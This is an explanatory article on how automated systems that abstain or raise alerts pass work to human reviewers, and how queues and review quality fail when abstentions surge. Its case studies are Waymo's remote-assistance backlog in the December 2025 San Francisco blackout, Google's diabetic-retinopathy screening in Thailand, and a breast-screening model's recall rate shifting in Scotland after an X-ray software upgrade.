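# Human reviewer capacity and alert fatigue when automated systems abstain more often

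## How abstaining systems pass work to people

Many automated systems decide most cases and pass the rest to a person. A bank's fraud model clears nearly every card payment and sends a few to an investigator. A program that reads medical scans grades most images and rejects some. A driverless car that cannot interpret a junction sends a help request to remote staff. C. K. Chow published a rule for this in 1957, for machines that read printed characters and could reject unclear ones. The arrangement works as long as the reviewers have time. When conditions change, the share of cases passed on can jump within hours, while the number of reviewers stays the same.

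Here *abstention* means the system declines to decide a case and passes it to a person or another fallback. Engineers also call this rejection or deferral. *Reviewer capacity* is the number of cases the available people can review properly in a given time.

### The threshold

Most abstaining systems attach a confidence score to each answer, often just the probability that the model assigns to its top choice. The operator picks a threshold, written τ. If the score reaches τ, the answer stands; if it falls short, a person gets the case. Two quantities describe the result. *Coverage* is the share of cases that the system decides by itself, so the abstention rate is one minus coverage. *Selective risk* is the error rate among the cases that the system decides by itself. In the notation of *GLiDE* (2026), a paper on a small decision model, with N cases, scores p, answers k and correct answers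 y:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\tau)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j}\mathbf{1}[p_j\ge\tau]\qquad \mathrm{Risk}(\tau)=\frac{\sum_{j}\mathbf{1}[p_j\ge\tau]\,\mathbf{1}[k_j\ne y_j]}{\sum_{j}\mathbf{1}[p_j\ge\tau]}$$

The bold 1 equals one when the condition in brackets holds and zero otherwise. In a hypothetical example, a system receives 10,000 cases a day and would get 95% of them right if it had to answer them all.

| Threshold | Decided by the system | Passed to people | Coverage | Errors among decided cases | Selective risk |
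|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10,000 | 0 | 100% | 500 | 5.0% |
| 0.70 | 9,600 | 400 | 96% | 360 | 3.75% |
| 0.85 | 8,800 | 1,200 | 88% | 176 | 2.0% |
| 0.95 | 7,000 | 3,000 | 70% | 35 | 0.5% |

Each row is an *operating point*, meaning a chosen threshold and the coverage and selective risk that result from it. Plotting these points for thresholds from zero to one gives a risk–coverage curve, which *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a paper on abstention in scientific reasoning, uses to compare systems. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) recounts a well-known example of such a point from image recognition. In 2017, Geifman and El-Yaniv reached a 2% error rate on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, by having their model answer for only 60% of the images. An error meant that the right label was missing from the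 model's five best guesses. A person would have had to label the other 40%.

The number of cases people must review to reach a given error rate depends on how well the system's scores separate right answers from wrong ones. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares real systems with an ideal one that hands over all its wrong answers before any right ones. In the invented example, all 400 cases that an ideal system handed over would be errors, leaving 100 errors among the 9,600 cases it kept, a selective risk of about 1%. The system in the table also hands over 400 cases, but only 140 of them are errors. Rescaling the scores so that answers scored at 90% are right nine times in ten does little to improve the separation. If the rescaling keeps the cases in the same order, reviewers get the same cases at any given coverage.

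Two systems with nearly the same accuracy can need very different numbers of reviewers. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI agents on 750 clinical audit questions, such as whether a patient in intensive care developed kidney injury after a CT scan. Each agent gave a verdict and a stated confidence, and a policy decided which verdicts to accept and which to send to a clinician. Two of the agents were right on 72.8% and 72.5% of cases when working alone. To meet a 76% reliability target, the more accurate one needed human review of 39.2% of cases and the other 29.6%. At 10,000 cases a day, the more accurate agent would need 960 more daily reviews.

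An abstention threshold is set outside the model, so whoever runs the system can change it in a minute. Some models can also answer "I don't know". As *GLiDE* points out, the model learns this answer from its training examples, so changing how often it appears generally means training again. An application can use both a threshold and an "I don't know" answer. *Learning to defer* goes further and trains a system to choose between deciding a case and sending it to a person, based on how good each is at deciding it.

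None of these methods accounts for reviewer capacity unless someone builds it in, and the number of cases sent to people can be very large. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention...*, compared methods on 15 datasets with rare classes, including fraud and machine failure. The method with the lowest average cost abstained on 71.9% of cases. Its average cost was 0.021 per case, on a scale where a false alarm counts as 1 and a missed case as 10. That average is possible only if each review is assigned a cost of about 0.03 or less, which is close to treating reviews as free.

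### Abstentions and alerts

With an *alert*, unlike an abstention, the system reaches a finding and asks a person to act on it or check it. For instance, it may flag that a patient could have sepsis or that a payment looks like money laundering. Alerts and abstentions often go to the same people, and the difference hardly matters for counting hours because what triggers a review doesn't change how long it takes. But evidence about how people respond to alerts applies only partly to abstentions, and vice versa.

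Reviewers of abstentions get the cases that the model finds hard. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) tested three models that predict whether a student will answer a question correctly, and found that the most uncertain fifth of predictions had an error rate 1.45 to 1.60 times that of the rest. Some of the cases that are hard for a model will be hard for people too, whereas an alert stream can be full of easy cases that a nurse dismisses at a glance.

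An alert, unlike an abstention, also contains a claim that can turn out to be false. *Alert fatigue* is the decline in attention and response as the number of alerts, or the share of false ones, rises. An abstention can still be unnecessary. In the table, the machine was right on 260 of the first 400 cases it handed over. But a reviewer who sees only the case never finds that out, and so has less reason to conclude that the requests are a waste of time. Findings about the number of alerts probably apply to abstentions too, but findings about the share of false alarms probably don't, at least not without adjustment.

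Alerts and abstentions also differ in what happens when nobody responds. An ignored alert usually leaves things as they were, and any harm appears later or never, while an ignored abstention leaves a case undecided, such as a payment on hold or a car stopped in the road. Raising the confidence a system needs before it answers gives reviewers more work, whereas raising the score that triggers an alert gives them less. These differences follow from how the two signals work, but only experiments can show how much they affect what a tired reviewer does.

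### Two effects of distribution shift

*Distribution shift* is a change between the data used to build or tune a system and the data it now receives. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) separates two kinds. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the possible answers stay the same, as when a classifier trained on photographs of cats is given paintings of cats. In semantic shift, new classes appear, so the right answer may not be among those the system can choose from.

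Either kind can make confidence scores unreliable, so that the system abstains too often or answers cases it should have left alone. Rabanser's doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), describes both failures. Reviewers notice excessive abstention at once because their queue grows, but they never see the cases the system should have passed to them, so errors in those answers go out unreviewed.

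Rabanser and Papernot's experiments are relevant to the silent version. They tested selective classifiers on artificially distorted toy data, on standard photographs with increasingly severe corruptions, and on tissue slides from a hospital outside the training set. As the shift grew stronger, accuracy at a given coverage fell further below the ideal, so abstaining no longer separated easy inputs from hard ones. They call the result "over-confidently wrong". Their tests cover mostly small images and synthetic data, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere, but the direction was the same in all three settings.

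An operator who judges a system's health by the size of its review queue can miss that the system is exceeding its error budget. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) tested thresholds certified, with 90% confidence, to keep selective risk (the error rate among cases the system decides) under a chosen budget, provided new data resemble the calibration data. The synthetic test data had six groups of cases that differed in how common errors were and how well the score identified them. With a 10% error budget and all six groups in both calibration and test data, selective risk never exceeded the budget in 100 trials, and the system decided 64% of cases. With three groups for calibration and the other three for testing, selective risk exceeded the budget in 27 trials, but the system still decided 62% of cases, so the review queue would have grown only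 slightly.

On real data the effect was mostly smaller. For detectors of AI-generated images, overruns rose from none to 2% of trials at a 10% budget and to 6% at a 20% budget. For detectors that identify faulty machines by sound, overruns reached 18–26% with three of four scoring methods, but only at a very loose budget of 40%. In one set of runs on machine sounds, the calibration average hid the detector's poor performance on valves, the machine type it handled worst. The threshold overran in 63% of the runs whose test data included valves and in none of the others.

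Zhou and Wang also tried computing a threshold for each known group and using the strictest. In the synthetic test at the 10% budget, overruns fell from 27% of trials to 1%, but coverage fell from 62% to 2%. In a system with 10,000 cases a day, 2% coverage means 9,800 reviews. An operator who guards against confident errors this way gets more cases than reviewers can handle.

Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, got better results with language models that choose among fixed options. They trained a separate score to predict the model's errors and certified a threshold on that score. Selective risk exceeded a 10% target in 3 to 5 of 27 shifted tests, against 5 to 15 when they used the model's top probability as the score. They state that no guarantee is possible for shifts that the calibration data do not contain. Their monitoring result may be more useful to anyone running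 a review team, since watching the abstention rate alone is not enough. A simple test that compares the recent mix of the model's answers with the usual mix caught 95–99% of shifts in how common each class was, which detectors based on confidence and on input features missed.

### The queue

At a threshold of 0.70, the invented system sends 4% of its 10,000 daily cases, or 400, to people. *Utilisation* is the number of cases arriving for review divided by reviewer capacity, so if the team can review 500 cases a day, utilisation is 0.8. Singh and colleagues express capacity as the number of reviewers multiplied by the rate at which each works. The queue is stable only while utilisation is below one.

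Now conditions change and the system abstains on 12% of cases. That makes 1,200 reviews a day for a team that can do 500, so the backlog grows by 700 a day. After five days it reaches 3,500, and a new case at the back of the line waits a week. If abstention then drops back to 4%, the team has only 100 reviews a day to spare and needs 35 days to clear the backlog. With 10% more capacity throughout, or 550 reviews a day, it would need only about 22 days.

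Below full load, a standard result from queueing theory gives the mean time that a case spends in the system, from arrival to decision:

$$W=\frac{1}{\mu-\lambda}$$

Here μ is capacity and λ is the arrival rate. With a capacity of 500 reviews per 24-hour day, W is 14 minutes at 80% utilisation, 58 minutes at 95% and 144 minutes at 98%. Raising utilisation from 95% to 98% adds more time than raising it from 0% to 95%.

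The formula makes strong assumptions. It requires cases to arrive at random and independently, at a steady average rate, and review times to vary in a particular way, with many short reviews and a few long ones. It also assumes that the reviewer never tires or goes home, that nobody gives up waiting, and that the queue has run long enough to settle. Finally, it treats the whole team as a single reviewer who needs under three minutes a case. With ten people who each do 50 a day, a review takes 29 minutes by itself, and the mean time including waiting is about 35 minutes at 80% utilisation. This difference matters less close to full load, because waiting makes up most of the total time. At or above full load the formula gives no answer, and the backlog arithmetic applies instead.

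The formula assumes that uncertain cases arrive independently, so that a rush gives way to a lull. That assumption fails when a shift makes many cases uncertain for one shared reason, such as a new scanner or a power cut, and the requests arrive together. Suppose 100 requests arrive at the same moment and no others come that day. Utilisation for the day is only 0.2, but at 2.9 minutes each, the last request waits almost five hours. The mean time, including the wait, is about 145 minutes, the same as the formula gives at 98% utilisation.

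Delay is one of three ways in which a human fallback fails, and the only one that shows up in a queue. The other two are *rubber-stamping*, which is approving the machine's proposal or closing a case without examining it, and *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or on the absence of an alert, without adequate checking. A reviewer with automation bias may look at the case and still defer to the machine's guess. Both can make a backlog disappear. If the same team gets through 1,200 cases a day by working faster, it spends 1.2 minutes on each instead of 2.9, and the dashboard shows no queue. Singh and colleagues hold the reviewer's error rate constant in their cost model and list fatigue among its limitations, since accuracy may well fall over a long shift. In the extreme case, using the table's figures, reviewers approve the machine's best guess on all 400 cases handed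 over at the 0.70 threshold. Then 140 wrong answers go through, and the day's errors come to 500, the same as with no threshold and no reviewers.

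## Waymo's robotaxis in the San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On the evening of 20 December 2025, driverless cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, sent requests to remote staff in San Francisco's power cut faster than the staff could answer them. A substation fire had cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights had gone dark. Cars that needed a person's confirmation before crossing waited at intersections until they got it, and some blocked emergency crews.

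### How a car asks for help

Waymo programmed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and then take turns. In some cases a car first sends a question to *remote assistance*, a team of people who see the car's view of the road and advise it. The car abstains on that crossing until an assistant confirms that it is safe and appropriate to go, so that it does not enter the intersection wrongly. Waymo (2026) described the procedure in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger service in driverless cars.

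According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the assistants answer specific questions, and the car's software can use or reject their advice. They do not drive the cars or watch particular ones. A message takes a median of 150 milliseconds one way to the American centres and 250 to those abroad, so a long wait on a working network almost always means that the assistants are busy. About 70 assistants, including a specialist team that deals with collisions and emergency services, were on duty worldwide at any given time in mid-February 2026. The fleet had 3,000 cars, or about 43 per assistant.

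One remote assistant for every 43 cars is enough if the cars rarely ask for help. If each answer took a minute and the whole fleet were on the road, the assistants would be fully occupied once each car asked every 43 minutes. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, states that all seven driverless-car companies the office wrote to in 2026 refused to disclose how often their cars ask.

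According to *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a Waymo blog post from the week of the power cut, the company adopted the confirmation step out of caution during its early deployment, and the step had worked in smaller outages. But the number of confirmation requests in a blackout grows with the number of cars caught in it. Waymo's fleet had grown, and the company said it was still refining the step to suit its new scale.

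It also matters where the car waits. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar of automated driving, describes some systems that keep moving safely or reach a "minimal risk condition" (a safe stopped state) while they wait for help. Others pause in an active lane where a human driver would not, and Smith argues that these hardly deserve the label "level 4", which engineers give to cars that need no human to take over. Several companies, including Waymo, told Markey's office that their cars are often designed to pull to the side if they cannot communicate with an assistant in good time, but on 20 December some Waymo cars waited at the intersection instead.

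### The evening by the clock

Waymo's filing gives these times.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 noon | Waymo detects the first dark signals. Its cars cross them without notable trouble for hours. |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts returning cars to depots because its own facilities have lost power. |
| About 5 pm | Confirmation requests climb far above their usual number, and answers slow down. |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends rides and speeds up parking and recalling its cars. |
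| Next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still off. |

Waymo does not explain why the surge came five hours after the first lights failed. It is also unclear what prompted the suspension. The filing presents it as a response to street conditions, while KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie contacted the company's chief executive and asked for the cars to be taken off the streets. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a second-hand summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, says Waymo stopped the service after his demand.

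Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They had 1,593 "stoppage events", which the commission defines as stops of 120 seconds or more in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. In over 96% of these, the car ended up driving on by itself, and in the rest, staff or emergency crews retrieved it. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports 63 or more manual retrievals, which is consistent with this. It also reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that is the number of stops, an average of about two per car.

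Waymo cautions that not all of these stops happened at dark signals. Some came from congestion, erratic drivers or ordinary merges, and without an expert's review of each stop, nobody can be sure that the car needed the help it got. The figures can also understate the disruption. The count leaves out a car that blocked a lane for 110 seconds, and the 96% includes a car that drove off after standing in the road for half an hour.

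According to the blog post, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. Even if every counted stop had happened at one of them, roughly three in four crossings would not have involved a two-minute stop. At a hearing on 2 March 2026, Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors how long the cars stood still. The company also redacts the length of stoppages from the data it reports to the state, according to *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure* (Hatlestad, 2026), a column by a climate campaigner.

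The city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes, KTVU reports. At least three cars got in the way of emergency crews, according to SFCTA. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. At the hearing, Waymo acknowledged that the surge in requests from cars had also slowed its answers on the hotline, which the city needed to get the stopped cars moved.

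### Why the answers came late

In IMPO's *Waymos Caused Chaos During San Francisco Power Outage*, Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, saw an "operational management failure" in which too many cars needed help at once, and no apparent fault in the cars' software. Smith, writing before he had Waymo's explanation, suggested that the outage might have cut the wireless link or that the cars might have rejected everything the assistants advised. A lost link was plausible, since Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage had also knocked out cellular networks. Waymo's explanation is a backlog of requests, and the high share of cars that eventually drove on fits slow answers better than a lost link. Confirming this would require the request logs, which only Waymo has.

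A hypothetical calculation shows how few requests per car could overload the assistants. If all 829 cars had been on the road at once and each had sent one request every ten minutes, Waymo would have received about 83 requests a minute. At one minute per answer, about 83 assistants would have had to work without a break, and more would have been needed to keep waits short. Two months later, Waymo had about 70 on duty for all its cities together. The number of cars on the road at any moment was surely below 829, because that count covers eleven hours, and neither the request rate nor the time per answer is public.

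With 70 assistants, utilisation in this example is 1.18, and a queue of bank payments would grow without limit. A queue of cars would not, because a car waiting for an answer does not send another question. If each car drives for ten minutes between an answer and its next question, the queue grows only until enough cars are standing to reduce new questions to 70 a minute. At that point 700 cars are driving and 129 are standing, and a typical wait would be just under the 120 seconds that define a stoppage.

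If each answer takes two minutes instead of one, because the scenes are confusing and the assistants are more careful, 70 assistants can handle 35 questions a minute. The system then settles with 350 cars driving and 479 stopped, each for almost 14 minutes. Doubling the answer time makes the wait more than seven times as long. The same happens with one-minute answers if half of the 70 assistants are busy with other cities.

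Delays on real streets can be worse than this. Smith points to pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, where answering a request from the car at the back of a jam doesn't free it until the car at the front moves. He has also seen companies in the industry with inadequate systems for sorting and assigning requests when requests exceed their capacity, which he warns can cause longer delays than the staff shortage alone would. Waymo told the supervisors in March that it had since created a triage system for operational problems. It would not tell them when it would increase its operational capacity or how many remote operators it has for each car on the road.

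### The alarm and the blackout marker

One of the two technical remedies in Waymo's filing is an internal alarm triggered by a sudden rise in requests about dark signals. It could have shortened the 55 minutes between the surge and the suspension, but it adds no assistants and goes off only when the queue is already forming. Waymo detected dark signals at noon on 20 December, so an alarm that compared the number of dark signals and nearby cars with the number of assistants on duty could have given hours of warning.

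An operator can calculate the threshold for such an alarm in advance. In the invented example with two-minute answers, 70 assistants can keep up with about 420 cars. Above that number, the company has to withdraw cars, and it should start early because recalled cars still have to drive through the same intersections and find free kerb space to park.

The other remedy is to have cars ask fewer questions. Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out and send that information to the cars there. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that Chinmay Jain, the company's director of product management, told the March hearing that cars which meet dark lights in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". If the marker eliminated nine in ten questions, the 829 cars in the example would need about 17 assistants even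 if each answer took two minutes, which is a greater improvement than any realistic amount of hiring could achieve.

The blackout marker raises coverage when conditions are least normal, whereas an abstaining system is supposed to lower it then. The argument for the marker is that it gives the car real information. A single dark light might be broken, or the car might be misreading a working light against the sun, but during a blackout the light most likely has no power. However, the marker doesn't show whether the driver on the left will take turns or whether a police officer is waving traffic through.

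The safety of this trade depends first on how the assistants used to answer the cars' questions. If they practically always told the car to go ahead, the questions served little purpose. If they held the car back once in 200 times, skipping 1,000 questions would send about five cars into intersections that a person would have kept them out of. Waymo has a record of the answers but has not published it. The count of 7,000 crossings is no substitute, because it combines crossings that a person confirmed with crossings that nobody checked.

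The waiver should also not apply where police are directing traffic, which the marker does not show. Police did this at some intersections during the outage, according to Waymo's blog post, and a four-way stop is the wrong rule there. Waymo recalled its robotaxis in November 2026 partly over how they handle manually controlled intersections, according to Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. Hogan does not connect the recall with the blackout marker, but the recall casts doubt on whether a car in a blackout can safely go without asking, because officers are most likely to be in the road during a large power cut. A car that detects a person in the intersection, or cannot rule one out, should still be able to ask, and an assistant would be free to answer because most other questions would be gone.

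Somebody has to draw the boundary of the marked region and remove the marker when the power returns. Errors that cars make under the marker will not show up in any queue, just as the overruns in Zhou and Wang's tests would not have. Assistants could review a random sample of unconfirmed crossings afterwards, when no car is waiting, and count those they would have stopped. This would estimate the error rate and take little staff time. Waymo has not said whether it does this.

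No public account describes the marker being used in a later blackout. Other disruptions have since stopped the cars, and a marker for power cuts does not apply to them. On 4 July 2026, when more than 100,000 people left the San Francisco waterfront after a fireworks show, robotaxis blocked intersections and left some people stuck behind them for over three hours, according to Entrepreneur's *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road*. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco* (2026) reported that cars stopped on flooded streets on 18 November and that Waymo paused its service in the city. Neither report says whether the assistants had fallen behind. A car that left the traffic lane before waiting, as Smith recommends, would do less harm in a blackout, a crowd or a flood, however long the assistants' queue was.

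### California's 30-second rule

Waymo told the utilities commission that the outage raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission's rulemaking to address. The relevant rules come from another agency, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which began revising its regulations before the outage and adopted the revisions on 28 April 2026. Under the DMV's *Order to Adopt*, makers of driverless cars below 10,001 pounds must certify, from 1 July 2026, that they run a dedicated telephone line for emergency officials. Remote staff who know the car's situation must answer within 30 seconds, whether an official calls that line or stands next to a car and asks for help through its voice link. The staff must be able to immobilise the car, move it as the official directs or let the official move it. When officials send an electronic message closing off an area, the company has two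 minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it.

A 53-minute hold would break this rule, and an ambulance crew facing a stopped car could expect a quick answer. But the limit covers calls from officials, not the questions that the cars send. A company could answer every emergency call in 20 seconds while hundreds of its cars waited 15 minutes for an assistant. If the same people handle both, the rule may even lengthen the cars' wait, because only the calls have a legal deadline. The two-minute closure message has a similar gap, because a car that is stopped while it waits for an answer may be unable to obey it.

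Other provisions address the cause more directly. Companies must have a redundant communications network and describe what a car does when the link fails, which addresses the concern about cellular networks. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists mandatory reports on immobilised vehicles and a power to limit a company's fleet size, locations, speed or operation in bad weather. Of these tools, only a limit on fleet size could keep the number of cars in proportion to the number of assistants. The DMV may impose one when public safety requires it, but the announcement mentions no required ratio. Mayor Lurie has asked the state for a stricter approach, "Prove it before you deploy it" (quoted in Hatlestad).

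The California DMV's draft would also have required a permit for each assistant. According to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the DMV dropped the permit after companies objected, partly because staff come and go, and partly because assistants only give guidance while the car keeps control of the driving. Assistants still need training and a driver's licence on record.

### A wrong answer in Austin

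The second reason for dropping the permit looks weaker after an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 am, an empty Waymo car came towards a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers to stop, and the car was the first vehicle to do so. It sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, some before the answer came, and there was no crash.

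The NTSB reports no backlog, and the weather was clear. The car was right to abstain and a person was available, but the person's answer led to a worse outcome than if the car had kept waiting. More staff would probably not have helped. The NTSB does not report how long the assistant took, how many other questions were open or what the video looked like, so the cause could be haste, a poor picture, a misread question or some other error. The wording of the question may also matter, because it combines whether the vehicle is a school bus with whether its signals are on, and a one-word "No" does not show which of the two the assistant meant.

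Waymo says its cars can reject bad advice, but Markey's report points out that this did not help either. One reason to expect this is that a car asks for help when its reading of the scene is uncertain, and it has little else with which to check the reply. Its ability to reject advice should work best when the advice contradicts something the car sees clearly, such as a pedestrian ahead, and worst on the questions for which it needs a person. Markey's report also asks whether the assistant held an American driving licence, since half of Waymo's assistants work abroad with local ones. The NTSB placed this assistant in Michigan, which makes a foreign licence a less likely explanation.

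One incident doesn't show how often assistants are wrong, and Waymo has not published their error rate. When one kind of mistake is far more harmful than the other, the company could ask for a second opinion before the car moves, or keep the car stopped until the bus retracts its stop arms. Either would lengthen the queue a little, but assistants would have the capacity for that on an ordinary morning.

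The NTSB's account is preliminary and does not give a probable cause. Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 to fix the school-bus problem with a software update, and on 9 November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. Most of the violations came after Waymo had reported the fix complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. The defect under review is that cars slow or stop and then pass the bus, as the car in Austin did. The regulator has not yet established the causes, including whether a remote assistant's answer contributed to any of the other cases.

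## Medical images: refused eye photographs in Thailand and breast X-rays after a software upgrade

In Thai clinics, an eye-screening program that Google was testing routinely ran into poor conditions and rejected a large share of nurses' photographs. The program looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes if nobody catches it early. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics. They found a conflict between the image quality the model required and what clinics with few resources could produce.

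### Why the program rejected photographs

Under the older routine, a nurse photographed the retina and sent the image to an eye specialist, usually at another site. Nurses emailed normal-looking images in batches covering several weeks, and Beede and colleagues report that the answers typically came one to two weeks later. Some nurses sent suspicious images by instant message and usually heard back within days. The process could take up to ten weeks, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Google's program could in principle give a result in less than ten minutes, while the patient was still in the clinic.

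The program gives a result only if the photograph passes a quality threshold. This threshold applies to the picture, whereas the ones in the earlier examples applied to the model's confidence in its answer. Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that the threshold exists because a blur or a dark area can hide parts of the eye that the model needs for a definite answer. A photograph of a healthy eye can therefore fail.

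Google's developers had trained the model on high-quality scans from patients in the United States and India, according to *AI in the "Real World"* (2020). The Thai nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. The program rejected more than a fifth of their images, MIT Technology Review reports. It was working as its designers intended, but they had planned for better photographs.

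Earlier Thai experience could have prepared them for a rate of this size. *A Model for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Communities in Thailand* (2008) warned that up to 30% of photographs taken through undilated pupils may be unreadable, and screeners in that project first gave each patient a drop of medication to widen the pupils. Elsewhere, in a study covered by The Hospitalist, 42.5% of retinal photographs from primary care were ungradable, against 14.5% from specialist settings, and some of the primary-care pictures showed an eyelid or the curtains. These projects used different cameras and probably different standards for readability, so their rates don't predict the rate at any particular clinic.

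### What a rejection cost

When the program rejected an image, the clinic told the patient to visit a specialist at another clinic on another day. That was hard for people who could not easily take time off work or had no car. Nurses sometimes spent time retaking or editing the photograph, and they were frustrated when they thought the eye was healthy and the trip unnecessary. The program ran on remote servers, so slow internet connections lengthened the wait for patients. One nurse told the researchers that patients had been waiting since 6 am and the clinic had screened only ten in the first two hours.

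Beede and colleagues observed that some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study because a referral could mean hardship. This would also have affected the data. If the patients who stayed out mostly lived far from a hospital, the study recorded the burden of referral on people who could bear it best.

When a fifth of images fail, the number of patients who need a specialist depends on how often both of a patient's photographs fail. With one photograph per eye, 1,000 patients provide 2,000 photographs, of which at least 400 fail. About 200 patients need a specialist if both photographs always fail together, and 400 do if every failure is in a different patient.

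Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists, and the health ministry aimed to screen 60% of those patients every year. At the lower figure of 200 patients per 1,000, a national programme on these terms would send 540,000 people a year to a specialist because of photograph quality alone. That is 2,700 for each retinal specialist, or more than ten per working day. If all of the country's roughly 1,500 ophthalmologists shared the visits, each would have a more manageable 360 a year, but the patients would still have to travel to them.

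Specialists had to look at every patient's images under the old routine too, so the program did not create their workload. It replaced a quick look at a screen with an appointment. Suppose that a specialist needs one minute to read a patient's photographs and 15 minutes to see a patient. Reading the photographs of 1,000 patients takes about 17 hours, while seeing 200 patients whose photographs the program rejected takes 50. At those speeds, a program that sends rejected patients straight to an appointment costs more specialist time than it saves once it rejects about 67 patients in 1,000. (Patients with visible disease need an appointment under either routine.)

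During the study, Google's team changed the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed the rejected images together with the patient's medical records, and patients no longer got an automatic referral. This required neither a new model nor a lower quality threshold. Beede writes that the change reduced unnecessary travel, missed work and anxiety. If each review takes two minutes, 200 reviews take under seven hours, plus the appointments for patients who turn out to need one.

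A lower threshold would also have reduced the number of rejections, but the program would then have graded pictures that its developers considered too poor for a safe answer, with unknown consequences. MIT Technology Review also mentions adjusting the model to cope better with imperfect pictures and training nurses to use their own judgement in borderline cases. There is reason for caution about relying on nurses' judgement, because most said they felt comfortable recognising retinopathy but could not tell how severe it was, and Beede and colleagues found that nurses varied in their ability to read the photographs.

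### The Thai trial

Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, tested the program on 7,651 patients at nine primary-care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. It detected 91.4% of the cases of vision-threatening disease, compared with 84.8% for the regional retina specialists who read the same images and whose workload it might reduce. It correctly cleared 95.4% of the patients without such disease, compared with 95.5% for the specialists.

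The trial referred 2,412 patients, or 315 per 1,000. This number includes patients with signs of disease, ungradable images or poor eyesight, so it does not show how many referrals came from the quality threshold. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* (2026), a review article, puts the share of images rejected in the trial at 8% to 39%. A clinic at the low end would have about 80 rejected images per 1,000 and one at the high end about 390, so staffing every site for the average would leave many overstaffed or understaffed. The trial also excluded patients whose eyes could not be photographed, and a national programme would have to send them somewhere too.

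A specialist read every image in the trial as a safety measure, so the program saved no reading time. Yuan and Lee (2022), in *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, a commentary published with the trial, call the savings in graders' work "implied but unproven". They also point out that the graders in Thailand's national programme are not retina specialists, so results might be worse than in the trial if those graders checked the program. Even perfect referrals help little if the health system has no specialist appointments available.

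### Breast X-rays in Scotland

Mia, a breast-screening program made by the London company Kheiron Medical Technologies, flagged roughly three times as many women in north-east Scotland after an upgrade to the X-ray machines' own software. Mia calculates a score from 0 to 1 for each woman's set of four images and recommends recall, meaning a return visit for further tests, when the score reaches a threshold. A research team ran it on 55,916 past screenings from the NHS service in Grampian, dated April 2016 to March 2019. Human readers had already decided these cases, so Mia's output affected no patient.

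Mia's flags are alerts, because the program gave a result for every woman in the test and flagged some for action. Its maker lists screenings for which it advises against using Mia, which is the closest equivalent to an abstention. The team removed 2,293 of the original 58,209 screenings (3.9%) because of that list.

At the maker's preset threshold of 0.1117, Mia flagged 47.7% of the women, whereas the service had recalled 5.0%. Kheiron had not previously evaluated Mia on this model of X-ray machine. The company used 16,204 of the screenings to calculate a local threshold of 0.2938. When the team applied it, they noticed that the flags had jumped on four of the five machines. Data stored with the images showed that each jump coincided with that machine's upgrade from software version 1.7 to 1.8. The fifth machine, a mobile unit, had no upgrade in the period, and Mia did not change. A change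 in the women being screened is an unlikely explanation, because the jumps happened on different dates.

| Reader and threshold | Women flagged per 1,000 | Share of screen-detected cancers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mia, maker's threshold (0.1117) | 483 | 98.3% |
| Mia, one local threshold (0.2938), old machine software | 83–132, depending on the month | – |
| Mia, one local threshold (0.2938), new machine software | 238–386, depending on the month | – |
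| Mia, separate thresholds for old (0.2712) and new (0.4319) software | 130 | 91.4% |
| First human reader | 54 | 86.1% |

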